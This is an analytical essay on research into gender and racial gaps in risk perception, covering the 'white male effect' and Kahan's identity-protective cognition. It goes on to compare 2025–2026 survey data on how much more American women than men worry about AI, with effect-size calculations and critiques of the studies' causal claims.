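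*Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) describes these men as "a discrete class". Removing them does close the gap, but that doesn't show that a separate class exists, because removing enough of the lowest scorers from any group with a low average will close the gap. Suppose that white men's scores followed a bell curve centred 0.7 standard deviations below everyone else's, with no separate group of fearless men. Removing the bottom 44% would then close the gap. Flynn and colleagues removed 40%, which is close to that, so a general shift among white men would fit their result about as well as a fearless minority would.

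Better evidence that these men were distinctive comes from their other answers.

| Characteristic or opinion | The 246 least worried white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| College or postgraduate degree | 42.7% | 26.3% |
| Politically conservative | 48.0% | 33.2% |
| Trusts the experts who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 62.6% | 39.7% |
| Trusts government and industry to manage technological risks | 48.0% | 31.1% |
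| Thinks the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights | 42.7% | 30.9% |
| Opposes letting local residents close a badly run nuclear plant | 50.4% | 25.1% |

These men trusted institutions and did not want to give the public more control over risk. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of being a white man from the effect of being unworried. Anyone who rates nuclear power as safe will probably trust the people who run it. The survey also included 101 white women and 23 non-white people whose ratings were as low as those of the 246 men. Comparing these two groups would have shown whether unworried white men differ from other unworried people, but Flynn and colleagues didn't report this.

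### The rival explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the gap, and each predicts something different about where it should shrink or disappear.

| Explanation | Why white men would see less risk | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | They know more science | No gap among equally well-informed people |
| Caring roles or biology | Women are more protective of life and health | A gap between men and women of every race |
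| Power and vulnerability | They control and benefit from technology, and others bear more of the harm | No gap among people who feel equally powerful and secure |
| Identity-protective cognition | Some of them dismiss dangers that threaten their standing in a valued group | A gap only among people with certain worldviews, which can reverse for other hazards |

Differences in knowledge are the weakest explanation for the gender gap in risk perception. The gap persists among people with the same education, and female physical scientists see more risk in nuclear technology than their male colleagues do. Women also rated the risks of AIDS and alcohol higher than men did, although technical training matters little for those judgments.

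Flynn and colleagues concluded that explanations based on caring roles or biology have trouble explaining the similar risk judgments of non-white men and women, since nobody supposes that Black men are more nurturing than white men. The psychologist Margo Wilson objected, telling Bennett that culture can hide a sex difference without removing it. Women in Chicago kill other women more often than men in England kill other men, yet in each ethnic group and culture she had studied, men killed men far more often than women killed women. She thought a fair test would compare men and women in closely matched circumstances. She added that nuclear power is much too recent for evolutionary theory to make predictions about it, so a survey about nuclear power cannot refute the theory.

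Explanations based on power and vulnerability have better support. In the 1994 survey, 45% of white respondents said there were serious environmental health problems where they lived. The share was about 20 points higher among non-white respondents and 30 points higher among Hispanic respondents. These answers may be accurate, since polluting sites are often in poor and non-white areas. But in the risk ratings, respondents judged the danger to the whole American public, which is the same whoever is answering. If exposure affected those ratings, people must have generalised from their own surroundings.

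Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, vulnerability, and justice in the face of risk*, tested this explanation with a national survey of 1,192 people. Those who felt vulnerable and thought that environmental harms fell unfairly on some groups gave higher risk ratings. These beliefs explained only part of the difference by race and sex, and they explained more of the difference by race than by sex. Marshall, in *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*, looked for the effect in "Cancer Alley", an industrial part of Louisiana. Residents' sense of control over events was the strongest predictor of how much risk they saw, but white men still saw less risk than other people who felt the same degree of control.

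The remaining gap does not refute the vulnerability explanation, because a few survey questions measure vulnerability only roughly, and a better measure might have accounted for more of the gap.

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to credit or dismiss evidence of danger in a way that protects one's standing in a valued group. In *What Fearless White Men Are Afraid of*, written for a general audience, Kahan argues that in a hierarchical way of life men earn respect by succeeding in business and public life, while women earn it mainly at home. The claim that industry is dangerous therefore threatens hierarchical men more than hierarchical women. Individualists respect commercial success in both sexes, so individualist men and women should be equally sceptical of the claim. Egalitarians and communitarians of both sexes already distrust industry and have no reason to resist it.

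### How an interaction works

Kahan's argument depends on an interaction effect, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose men and women rate a hazard from 0 to 10, and each person has a hierarchy score *H* from 1 (most egalitarian) to 5 (most hierarchical). Let *F* be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and suppose the ratings follow this equation:

rating = 9 − 1.5*H* − 0.8*F* + 0.8(*F* × *H*)

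The last term is the interaction. It is zero for men, so each extra point of hierarchy lowers their rating by 1.5. For women, each extra point lowers the rating by 1.5 − 0.8, or 0.7.

| Hierarchy score | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

If men and women both have an average worldview score of 3, a pollster who ignores worldviews will report that women rate the hazard 1.6 points higher than men on average. But the gap is zero among the most egalitarian people and 3.2 points among the most hierarchical.

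The −0.8 in front of *F* is the gap in worry between women and men at a hierarchy score of zero, which nobody can have on this scale. It therefore doesn't show that women worry less than men. Because the equation includes an interaction, the coefficient for sex means little by itself.

Worldviews could also produce a gender gap without interacting with gender. If more men than women held hierarchical views, men would worry less on average even if men and women with the same views worried equally. These two possibilities require different evidence, and Kahan's survey tested for both.

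### Kahan's survey of 1,800 Americans

Kahan and his co-authors surveyed 1,844 American adults by telephone in the summer of 2004 and oversampled Black respondents. They described the study in a working paper, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005), and published a substantially revised version in 2007. The working paper called the motive "status anxiety", and the published article called it identity-protective cognition. The figures below come from the working paper.

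The survey covered environmental, gun and abortion risks. The environmental questions were about nuclear power, global warming and pollution. The gun questions compared the danger of too little gun control with the danger of too much. On abortion, respondents said whether women who had one were putting their health at risk. Kahan and colleagues included abortion because they expected it to threaten women with hierarchical worldviews, whose standing depends on motherhood, more than it threatened men.

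White men were more likely than any other group to be both hierarchical and individualist. About 49% scored above the sample's median on both scales, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of Black women and 8% of Black men. At least half of Black men and at least half of Black women were egalitarian communitarians.

The researchers used regression, which estimates how strongly each trait predicts an outcome among people who are alike in the other traits. A standardised coefficient of 0.14 for being a woman means that environmental concern is 0.14 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in the gender variable. All three models below also include age, income, education, political views and thrill-seeking.

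| What the model for environmental risk adds | Being a woman | Being Black | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.14 | 0.05 | 21% |
| Both worldview scales | 0.11 | 0.02 (not significant) | 27% |
| A marker for hierarchical white men, without the worldview scales | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) | 24% |

Adding the worldview scales removed the racial difference in environmental concern. Black respondents were more concerned because more of them held egalitarian and communitarian views. The gap between men and women barely shrank, so differences in worldview explain little of it unless the size of the gap depends on worldview.

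Kahan and colleagues concluded that it does, because hierarchy reduced concern more among men than among women. They found similar interactions between sex and hierarchy for guns and abortion. They then added the marker in the last row of the table to show that hierarchical white men produced the whole environmental gap. The coefficient for being a woman fell almost to zero.

That last step is less convincing than it looks. The marker separates out hierarchical white men, so the coefficient for being a woman now compares all women, including hierarchical women, with the remaining men, nearly all of whom are egalitarian or Black. Those men would be more worried than the average man even if the gap between men and women were the same in every worldview. A fair comparison is between men and women with the same worldview. The next table subtracts white men's average rating from white women's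 within each group. The scales have a standard deviation of about 0.6 for the environment and for guns, and about 0.8 for abortion.

| Worldview | Environment | Guns | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

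The gap depends on worldview. It is large among hierarchical individualists for all three risks, while among egalitarian communitarians it disappears for guns and is not significant for abortion. On the environment, however, it shrinks gradually. White women were significantly more concerned than white men in three of the four groups, including egalitarian individualists, among whom Kahan had predicted no difference. The gap of 0.12 in the fourth group was not significant, but that group had only about 100 white men and 200 white women, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

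The interactions also did little to improve the prediction of individual answers. Including them raised the variance explained from 40% to 42% for guns and left it unchanged at 27% for the environment and 21% for abortion. Worldviews were much more useful as direct predictors, especially for guns, where adding them had raised the variance explained from 27% to 40%.

Contrary to the hypothesis, Black respondents saw more danger in abortion than white respondents did, even after the researchers controlled for worldviews. Looking for an explanation afterwards, the researchers found that many Black egalitarians held traditional views on gender roles. When they controlled for this too, the remaining difference by race was no longer significant. They suggest that some Black Americans take conservative positions on sex and the family to counter racist stereotypes, but they call this explanation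 "conjectural", and it needs testing on new data.

The gaps among white respondents may also have a simpler explanation. In both hierarchical groups, women scored higher than men on all three scales. According to the theory of identity-protective cognition, this is because environmental and gun risks threaten the men's standing and abortion threatens the women's. But the result would be the same if women generally reported more danger than men and egalitarian values happened to narrow the difference. Separating these explanations would require a danger that should frighten hierarchical men more than others. The gun questions partly covered one, the fear of being left defenceless, but the researchers combined those answers with answers about fear of guns in a single score.

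### What hierarchical, individualist white men fear

Kahan looked for such dangers in a spring 2013 survey, which he described in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project. Respondents rated each item on his "industrial strength" scale. He compared the ratings of white men who were both hierarchical and individualist, less than a sixth of the population, with those of everyone else.

As expected, these men were much less worried about climate change and guns. But they were more worried than everyone else about several other things:

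- restrictions on handguns
- environmental and other government regulation
- the decriminalisation of marijuana
- privately owned drones

This is evidence against the idea that these men are simply brave or indifferent to danger, because someone with a generally low sense of danger should rate every risk as low, including drones. Everyone rated childhood vaccines as low in risk, and both groups were about equally worried about genetically modified food.

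The ratings of government regulation partly repeat answers on the individualism scale, so they are weaker evidence than the ratings of marijuana and drones, which do not mention regulation. However, Kahan did not predict the result for drones in advance. The post also compares these men with everyone else, not with women who share their outlook. Hierarchical, individualist women may fear gun restrictions just as much, in which case the result would show the influence of worldview but not of sex.

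The early surveys are harder for Kahan to explain. White men in the 1994 survey rated all 25 hazards lower than white women did, and the gap between white men and everyone else in the share choosing "high risk" was especially large for suntanning, stress and alcohol. It's hard to see how a man would lose standing by admitting that sunburn is bad for him. Identity protection could account for white men's views of nuclear power, but explaining the rest seems to require a broader tendency to report less danger.

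The 2004 and 2013 surveys also couldn't show people dismissing evidence, because respondents weren't given any. In a separate experiment, Kahan's group gave people figures that were hard to interpret. When the figures described a trial of a skin rash treatment, people with good numerical skills did much better than others. When the same figures described the effects of a gun ban, answers divided along political lines and became less accurate. This is more direct evidence that people reason in ways that favor their own side. It still doesn't establish their motive, since someone with no group loyalty at stake may also check a result more carefully when it contradicts what they already believe.

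### Conservative white men and worry in general

Nine Gallup surveys of American adults, taken between 2001 and 2010, offer a separate test that uses political ideology instead of worldview scales. Conservative white men worried less about environmental problems than other Americans did. Being conservative, being white and being male were each associated with worry, but the combination predicted even less worry than the three associations added together. The result also held among people who worried equally about other problems. After controlling for political ideology, white men in general did not differ significantly from other Americans on an index of environmental worries, and the difference in worry about the quality of the environment was only borderline significant.

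On environmental risk, the Gallup surveys support Kahan's view that much of the white male effect comes from one politically distinctive group of white men. But conservative white men were no less worried than others about a range of problems unrelated to the environment, and political ideology was not significantly related to worry about those problems. Women still reported more worry about them than men, and non-white respondents more than white respondents.

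The surveys show two patterns that are easy to confuse. Conservative white men worry unusually little about environmental dangers, which usually lead to calls for regulation. Women and non-white Americans report more worry about problems in general, whatever their politics. Identity-protective cognition fits the first pattern but is not obviously needed to explain the second. A survey could therefore find women more worried than men about a technology, including AI, even if it has not yet become a political issue.

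In an opinion essay for Undark, Catherine Buni and Soraya Chemaly extended the white male effect to politics, using it to explain white men's support for Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They cite August 2020 research by Slovic and others, in which white conservative men were more likely than other Americans to support violence that they considered morally right. That research concerns willingness to harm an enemy, not how dangerous people think a hazard is, so it does not test the white male effect.

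### Outside the United States

If the gap comes from biology, it should appear in every country. If it comes from unequal power or traditional roles for men and women, it should be smaller where the sexes are more equal. Sweden is among the more equal countries, and Olofsson and Rashid (2011) found no white male effect there, which they attributed to the relative equality between Swedish men and women.

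Their explanation is plausible, but one country can't establish it. Sweden also differs from the United States in trust in institutions, public health care and the politics of the environment, among other things, and these might matter as much as equality between the sexes. However, Flynn and colleagues included Swedish surveys on nuclear waste and prescription drugs among the studies in which men tended to see less risk than women, so Swedish men and women seem to have differed on some hazards, at least before the 1994 survey.

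In a 1993 Canadian survey, women gave higher risk ratings than men to 37 of 38 hazards, with heart pacemakers the only exception. This gap is nearly as uniform as the American result from around the same time. To show a white male effect, however, researchers must also find that non-white men rate hazards more like women than like white men, and race and ethnicity do not divide every society as they divide the United States.

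Even if the effect were clearly absent in Sweden, that would not show which social explanation is right. Kahan would expect a smaller gap where few men depend on traditional male roles for respect, and Flynn and colleagues would expect a smaller gap where women have more power. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need surveys in several countries that measure worldviews, felt power and risk perception in the same people. The worldview questions would also have to work in each country, and the American ones did not work in Seoul.

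## How much more women worry about AI than men

American women report more worry about AI than American men do, as they did about nearly every hazard in the surveys by Flynn, Kahan and their colleagues. The gap is usually between 6 and 15 percentage points on broad questions about whether AI is worrying, harmful or moving too fast. On narrower questions it ranges from 0 to 17 points, and men are occasionally more critical than women.

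### Pew's survey of February 2026

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 members of its American Trends Panel, a standing group it uses to represent American adults, from 17 to 23 February 2026. It asked whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, both for the respondents personally and for society. *The gender gap in AI*, which Pew published in June 2026, gives the answers by sex.

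| Expected impact of AI over 20 years | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| On them personally: positive | 29% | 17% |
| On them personally: negative | 27% | 33% |
| On them personally: equally positive and negative | 27% | 27% |
| On them personally: not sure | 16% | 22% |
| On society: positive | 22% | 11% |
| On society: negative | 36% | 43% |
| On society: equally positive and negative | 30% | 31% |
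| On society: not sure | 12% | 15% |

Men and women differed more over the benefits of AI than over the harm. Women were 6 points more likely than men to expect AI to be bad for them personally, but 12 points less likely to expect it to be good for them. On AI's effect on society, the gaps were 7 points for harm and 11 for benefit. So part of what reporters call women's greater worry is a lower expectation of benefit, and the gap would be wider in a poll only about benefits than in one only about harm.

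Subtracting the negative answers from the positive ones gives men a score of +2 for AI's effect on themselves and −14 for its effect on society, and women −16 and −32. Women scored 18 points lower than men on both questions. Both sexes expected AI to be worse for society than for themselves.

Pew also found that 68% of women and 58% of men said AI was advancing too quickly, while 14% of women and 23% of men thought the pace was about right. Very few women or men thought it was too slow. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) republished these results in October, and they do not come from a second survey.

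### The size of the gap

Pew asked people what they expect. Interviewers for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) telephoned 1,397 American adults between 19 and 23 March 2026 and asked directly, "How concerned are you about AI?"

| Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 32% | 44% |
| Somewhat concerned | 41% | 43% |
| Not so concerned | 13% | 7% |
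| Not concerned at all | 12% | 5% |

The gap is 12 points if we count only people who were very concerned, and 14 points if we add those who were somewhat concerned. To get an effect size, we can score the answers from 1 (not concerned at all) to 4 (very concerned). Men then average 2.95 and women 3.27, and the standard deviation within each sex is about 0.89:

*d* = (3.27 − 2.95) / 0.89 ≈ 0.36

The gap is between the conventional thresholds for a small and a medium effect. If worry follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would be more worried than a randomly chosen man about 60% of the time. Sex explains only about 3% of the variance in the answers, so knowing someone's sex helps little in guessing how worried they are. In the poll, 25% of men and 12% of women were unconcerned about AI.

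The gap for AI, 0.36 standard deviations, is about as large as the gap for environmental risks, including nuclear power and climate change, in Kahan's 2004 survey. The coefficient for being a woman in that survey is equivalent to a gap of about 0.28 standard deviations, and the gap among white respondents with similar worldviews was between 0.2 and 0.5.

This comparison is rough. Kahan's survey is more than twenty years older than Quinnipiac's, and it gave a single score for all environmental risks, so the gap for nuclear power alone could have been larger. A score built from several questions also tends to produce a larger *d* than a single question, because some of the random variation in people's answers cancels out. Because the gap for AI comes from one question, it looks slightly more impressive.

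The *d* of 0.36 for AI is not directly comparable with the *d* of about 0.7 in the 1994 survey by Flynn and colleagues, because the 1994 figure came from an average of many ratings and compared white men with everyone else. The two figures therefore don't show that AI divides the sexes only half as much as other hazards do. A proper comparison would ask the same people to rate AI, nuclear power and climate change on the same scale.

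### How the gap changes with the question

Quinnipiac asked about many aspects of AI in the same calls, so we can compare gender gaps across questions without worrying that the samples differ. The poll's margin of error is 3.3 points for the whole sample, but about twice that for a difference between two halves of it, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 7 points between men and women.

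| Answer, March 2026 | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in health care | 36% | 53% | 17 |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (employed people only) | 23% | 39% | 16 |
| Oppose an AI data centre in their community | 58% | 72% | 14 |
| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day life | 49% | 61% | 12 |
| AI is developing faster than they expected | 45% | 56% | 11 |
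| AI will do more harm than good in education | 59% | 69% | 10 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 65% | 74% | 9 |
| Oppose the military using AI to select targets | 48% | 55% | 7 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 72% | 75% | 3 |
| Businesses are not open enough about their use of AI | 76% | 77% | 1 |
| Government should ban AI-generated images and audio in political ads | 37% | 38% | 1 |
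| Unwilling to work under an AI supervisor | 80% | 81% | 1 |
| Can hardly ever trust information from AI | 27% | 27% | 0 |

The gap is widest on questions about whether AI will harm people, and it nearly disappears on questions about rules for governments and companies. Men who expect AI to be useful still want it regulated. A ceiling effect, in which both sexes agree so strongly that there is no room for a gap, could partly explain the small gap on having an AI supervisor, which four in five people rejected. It can't explain the small gaps on political advertising and trust, where only a minority of each sex chose the most hostile answer.

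The gap between men and women on jobs depended on how the question was worded. They were 9 points apart on whether AI would reduce the number of jobs in general and 16 points apart on whether it threatened their own. In Pew's survey, by contrast, it made no difference whether people were thinking of themselves or of society. The 16-point gap has a larger margin of error than the others because only the 800 employed respondents answered that question.

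Opposition to data centres is an odd item on the list, because a person can object to having one nearby without being afraid of AI. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Men and women gave broadly similar reasons.

The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) Poll is more useful for comparing particular harms. It surveyed 803 Maryland adults from 21 to 25 October 2025 and asked those who had heard at least a little about AI how concerned they were about seven possible harms. *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Grutzik, 2025) reports the percentages who were "very" concerned about each.

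| Concern | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replacing human jobs | 50% | 67% | 17 |
| Effect on education, critical thinking and learning | 56% | 72% | 16 |
| Environmental impact of data centres | 51% | 63% | 12 |
| Police use of facial recognition | 43% | 54% | 11 |
| Decline in face-to-face contact | 55% | 57% | 2 |
| Identity theft or impersonation, for example with manipulated video | 82% | 84% | 2 |
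| Misinformation and political propaganda | 87% | 84% | −3 |

Here, too, a gap smaller than about 7 points could plausibly be due to chance, so the three-point reversal on misinformation is best read as no difference. Impersonation and misinformation were also the two things people feared most. More than 80% of each sex chose the strongest answer available, so the question couldn't measure any extra worry among women.

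A national poll with a similar question did find a gap. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on calls to 1,562 American adults from 3 to 7 April 2025, reported that 67% of women and 59% of men were very concerned about political leaders using AI to spread fake or misleading information. Unlike the Maryland question, this one specified who was spreading the information, which may matter, but the national result still casts doubt on any claim that women and men are equally worried about deepfakes.

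The two polls also differ on facial recognition, the closest either comes to a question about privacy. In Maryland, women were 11 points more likely than men to be very concerned about the police using it. In the national poll, 41% of women and 42% of men said they would not be comfortable with AI helping the police to identify suspects. The Maryland question presented facial recognition as a possible problem, whereas the national one mentioned its purpose. Yet more women than men in the national poll said they would not be comfortable with AI screening job applications (68% against 59%), loan applications (73% against 61%) and health insurance claims (76% against 66%).

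Men were more negative than women on one question in the April 2025 poll, with 42% of men and 33% of women saying that the people and organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests. Women were more likely to say that they didn't know enough to judge (59% against 48%). By March 2026 the gap had shrunk to 4 points (49% of men and 45% of women), which is within the margin of error. Men's greater suspicion in 2025 was thus partly a greater readiness to give an opinion, which could also affect other questions that offer a "don't know" option. In Pew's survey, for example, women were 6 points more likely than men to be unsure how AI would affect them.

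### Chatbot use and worry over time

Men took up chatbots earlier than women, but women have nearly caught up. In Pew's surveys, 39% of men and 28% of women had used one in 2024. By February 2026 the figures were 50% and 47%. Men were still more likely to use chatbots every day (27% against 20%) and to say that chatbots helped their productivity (35% against 25%).

Some of the narrowing may come from a change in how Pew asked the question. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and the question was whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026 it asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. Quinnipiac found almost no gap in either of its polls. In April 2025, 32% of men and 34% of women said they never used AI tools, and in March 2026, 26% of men and 28% of women said they never had. Whether or not the gap narrowed, about as many women as men had tried AI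 by early 2026.

If worry depended mainly on whether people had tried AI, women's worry should have moved closer to men's. Quinnipiac repeated several questions after eleven months, which allows a partial test of this.

| Answer | Men 2025 | Women 2025 | Gap 2025 | Men 2026 | Women 2026 | Gap 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in day-to-day life | 37% | 51% | 14 | 49% | 61% | 12 |
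| More harm than good in education | 49% | 58% | 9 | 59% | 69% | 10 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 51% | 61% | 10 | 65% | 74% | 9 |
| Concerned about their own job (employed people only) | 16% | 27% | 11 | 23% | 39% | 16 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 64% | 74% | 10 | 72% | 75% | 3 |

On the four questions about harm, the average gap between women and men was 11 points in 2025 and 12 in 2026. Both sexes became much more pessimistic, and by similar amounts. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, for example, rose by 12 points among men and 10 among women. On three of the four questions, the share of men taking the more pessimistic view in 2026 was above or close to the share of women who had done so in 2025, but women's share had also risen.

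The gap on regulation seems to have closed, because men became more dissatisfied with the government while women's views barely changed. But with polls of this size, the gap would have to change by about 9 points before we could be fairly confident that the change was real. The 7-point fall on regulation and the 5-point rise on people's own jobs could both be noise. Two polls less than a year apart are also little evidence of a trend.

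Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results up to a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The report breaks down the answers by age but not by sex, so it doesn't show whether the gender gap changed. A change in the gap would be most interesting between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were more concerned rose by 14 points.

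Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* They listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main weaknesses. They also warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they ask and when, so it is risky to infer a trend from different pollsters' surveys.

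Later polls show no sign that the gap is closing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from 55% in March. In October, Peck's *Women don't like AI. They have reasons* (2026) reported on a survey in which women were far more negative about AI than men.

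### Differences by country, age and education

Women also worry more than men in some countries outside the United States, but not in all. In spring 2025 Pew asked adults in 25 countries its question about concern and excitement. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%, and that women were among the groups most likely to feel that way. However, Pew Research Center (2025) reports a difference between men and women in only "some" of the countries. In Britain, for example, 47% of women and 32% of men were more concerned than excited. If worry follows a bell curve, that is a *d* of about 0.4, close to the American figure.

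In Sweden, women and men also differ on AI policy. Dagens PS's *Därför vill kvinnor reglera AI mer* ("Why women want to regulate AI more") describes a survey of 1,082 people by the polling company Novus. Women were more likely than men to expect AI to be transformative and to want regulation and stronger safety nets for workers, while men were more inclined to let AI develop freely. These views are not a measure of risk perception, and they differ from the American result of March 2026, when almost equal shares of men and women wanted more regulation.

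Age complicates the comparison between men and women because the relation between age and worry has been changing. Economics Observatory notes that in every country in Pew's 2025 survey, people aged 50 and over were more likely to be concerned than those aged 18 to 34. In Greece, 59% of the older group were concerned and 18% of the younger. The difference was small in the United States, where younger people have since become more worried. The share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026, while the share among those aged 65 and over rose from 43% to 59%. Gallup (2026) also found that young adults had become more sceptical of AI on several measures.

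An NBC News poll from the same spring surveyed 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 26% had a favourable view of AI and 46% a negative one, a net rating of −20. The Greek Courier (2026), a blog that reproduced part of NBC's report, gives net ratings of −41 among women aged 18 to 49 and +2 among men over 50. These groups differ in age as well as gender, so the 43-point gap between them cannot be attributed to gender alone.

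Young men seem to have been negative about AI too. Men and women aged 18 to 34 together had a net rating of −44. If half of those voters were women, young men would have been neutral only if young women were at −88, which is hard to believe. The poll measured how much people liked AI, and someone can dislike a technology without thinking it dangerous.

The evidence on education is thinner. People with less education were more likely to be concerned in about half of Pew's 25 countries, although in several of those countries they were also less likely to answer. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, Americans with and without a four-year degree were almost equally likely to be very concerned about AI (39% and 38%), but those without one were more likely to expect it to do more harm than good in their daily lives (58% against 51%). A Fox News poll found that 60% of women without a college degree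 had an unfavourable opinion of AI, compared with 54% of all voters. To show whether the gender gap grows or shrinks with education, a pollster would also need to report figures for women with degrees and for men with and without them.

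## Why women worry more about AI

By early 2026 about as many American women as men had tried AI, but women still worried about it more, so not having tried it can't be the whole reason. Researchers have proposed five main causes. Women may dislike taking risks more than men do (risk aversion), have more to lose from AI (risk exposure), know less about it or use it less, expect less benefit from it, or care more about harm to other people.

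A trait can explain the gap only if it differs between men and women and also affects how much a person worries about AI. Researchers call such a trait a mediator. Men and women differ in height, but height presumably doesn't affect how much they worry about AI. Reading about AI accidents may frighten people, but it can't produce a gender gap unless women read about them more than men do.

### Risk aversion and risk exposure

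The political scientists Beatrice Magistro and Sophie Borwein and three co-authors examined risk aversion and risk exposure together in a January 2026 paper in the journal PNAS Nexus. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues had already outlined the main results in a conference abstract, *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*.

The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians for a study in November 2023. The respondents came from a panel of people who had volunteered to take surveys, so they may not be typical of the public. They rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the potential risks of generative AI outweighed its benefits for themselves and their communities. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38.

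*Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, in Northeastern Global News, reported this as women being about 11% more likely than men to think the risks outweighed the benefits. The 11% is only the difference between the two averages. Both averages were below 5, the middle of the scale, so the typical man and the typical woman both leaned slightly towards disagreeing with the statement. If the standard deviation was about 2.5 points, which is plausible for a scale of this length, *d* was about 0.2, somewhat smaller than the 0.36 in Quinnipiac's poll. Magistro compares the gap with the one on trade policy, where women are more protectionist than men and researchers have long thought risk is part of the reason.

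The survey measured risk aversion by offering people a choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of winning $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so people who chose the guaranteed money were risk-averse in the strict sense. Women chose the guaranteed money more often than men at every level of education.

Risk exposure is harder to measure, because nobody knows which jobs AI will eventually change. The researchers mainly used education as their measure, assuming that people with a university education can adapt more easily, and checked the results against measures of how exposed each person's job was. Among people without a university education, women were more exposed than men, largely because more of them did clerical, administrative and service work.

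Exposure was associated with worry, since people with less education saw more risk in AI. But women saw more risk than men with the same level of education. According to Fortune (2026), women also saw more risk than men both in jobs that AI is likely to complement and in jobs that it might automate. Exposure, as measured here, can therefore be only part of the explanation.

The gender gap varied with risk aversion. Among people who chose a gamble over guaranteed money, men and women thought AI about equally risky. The gap was clear only among those who took the guaranteed money.

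It is tempting to read this as proof that risk aversion explains the gap, but an example with invented numbers shows why it doesn't.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who take the guaranteed money | 70% | 80% |
| Average AI rating of those who gamble | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average AI rating of those who take the guaranteed money | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Average AI rating overall | 4.42 | 4.88 |

The overall gap between women and men is 0.46. If women had gambled as often as men, their average would have been (0.3 × 4.0) + (0.7 × 5.1) = 4.77, and the gap would have been 0.35. Women's greater risk aversion therefore accounts for 0.11 of the gap, about a quarter. The rest is between cautious women and cautious men, who gave the same answer to the lottery question.

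The real share could be larger or smaller than a quarter. In a Caltech announcement, Magistro calls risk "a key part of the puzzle". That description is fair, because the results don't show that risk aversion and exposure together account for the whole gap.

A finer measure of risk aversion might explain more of the gap between men and women. The lottery question puts a person who slightly prefers the guaranteed $1,000 in the same group as one who would accept $300 to avoid the gamble. If more of the very cautious people are women, that alone could produce a gender gap in worry about AI within the group.

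Answers to the question may also partly reflect people's finances. Someone with no savings has good reason to take the $1,000, and women earn less than men on average. The researchers adjusted the ratings for age, education and country, but apparently not for income. The economist Julie Nelson (2013) also doubts that women in general are more risk-averse than men. She examined published economics articles on the subject for signs of stereotyping and confirmation bias, and concluded that the evidence was far weaker than economists had claimed. Women in Magistro's sample did choose the safe option more often, but this doesn't show that women are generally more cautious.

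### The job-gain experiment

Magistro and her co-authors also ran a preregistered experiment, recording their plans before they collected the data. Participants read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers varied the chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%, and asked participants how much they supported adoption.

When the job gain was certain, men and women supported AI adoption about equally. As the chance of a gain fell, support fell among both, but more among women. At a 30% chance, women's average support was 2.63 out of 5 and men's was 2.98. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*, women also supported government intervention more when job losses were likely, while men's views on regulation barely changed.

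Because the researchers varied the odds themselves, the experiment shows that worse odds reduced support, and reduced it more among women. It is weaker evidence about why. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". But a 30% chance of a job gain is worse than a 50% chance and also slightly less uncertain, because the gain probably won't happen.

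Lowering the odds therefore changed both how bad the likely result was and how hard it was to predict. Women might react more strongly because they dislike uncertainty, because they expect to lose their own jobs, or because they care more about the people who do. A test of risk aversion would have to keep the average outcome the same, for example by comparing a certain gain of 10 jobs with a 50% chance of gaining 20.

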